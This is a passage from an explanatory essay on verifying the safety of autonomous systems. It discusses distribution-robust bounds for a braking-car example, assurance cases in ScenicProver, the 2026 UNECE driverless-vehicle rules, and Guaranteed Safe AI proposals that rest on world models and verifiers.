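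A proof can also cover a whole family of distributions. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) requires a property to hold for every distribution in a given set, for example when nobody knows the exact distribution of the noise in an image. For the braking car, a simple version assumes that no situation is more than five times as likely on the road as in the program. The real failure probability is then at most five times the model's 0.023%, or about 0.12%. This would still not cover wet roads, because their probability in the program is zero, and five times zero is zero.

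Other methods let the conditions change during operation. Watson et al. give an error bound that holds for any order of changes between known scenarios, provided the current scenario and the system's position determine how perception errors are distributed. Conformal prediction uses past data to set ranges within which future behaviour should fall with a chosen probability, but its guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. To address this, the planner in *When Environments Shift* (2026) observes a quantity such as traffic density, generates synthetic data for the current value, and widens the ranges to allow for errors in the generator. This works only if the observed quantity accounts for the change.

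### Assurance cases and regulation

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with the evidence for each step. ScenicProver prints one as a tree, with each branch ending in a test, a proof or an assumption. In the braking case, the tree shows that the 99% for the brakes is an assumption, and how many simulations support the figure for perception. It has no separate entry for the assumption that the simulator resembles a real road.

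Zheng and colleagues argue that proofs, statistics, simulations and field observations differ in strength and should not be reduced to a single confidence score. They want engineers to update assurance cases during operation. If a new detector still satisfies its old contract, for example, engineers might need to recheck only the detector's part of the case. The differences in strength are a good reason to publish the whole tree alongside the 94.59%, since the percentage alone doesn't show which parts rest on assumptions.

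Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator that requires a car to keep a minimum distance in a given percentage of cases with a given confidence. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation instead requires manufacturers to show through a safety case that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and to monitor it in service. Virtual testing tools must also meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

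The proposal for the related technical regulation calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). According to a March session report on the same site, the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft does not set a single performance threshold. Under such rules, a bound like 0.023% could support a safety case, but the manufacturer would also have to defend the simulator and the environment model. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of a regulatory framework and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

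### Guaranteed safe AI

The same dependence on a model appears in proposals for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. These closely match the environment model, the requirement and the check in formally-driven simulation. The verifier's guarantee, whether a proof or another quantitative assurance, is relative to the world model.

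The proposal requires the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, but not to be a complete model of the world. Where feasible, it also requires the model to allow more behaviour than can occur, as a precaution. ScenicProver's bounds meet these requirements only in part, because its simulator produces typical behaviour according to stated probabilities and need not include everything that could happen.

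*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but notes that they are still hard to build. The difficulty is likely to grow with the range of things a system can affect. The braking program has two random quantities and still leaves out wet roads, while a model for a general-purpose assistant would have to cover the assistant's effects on people, software and institutions.
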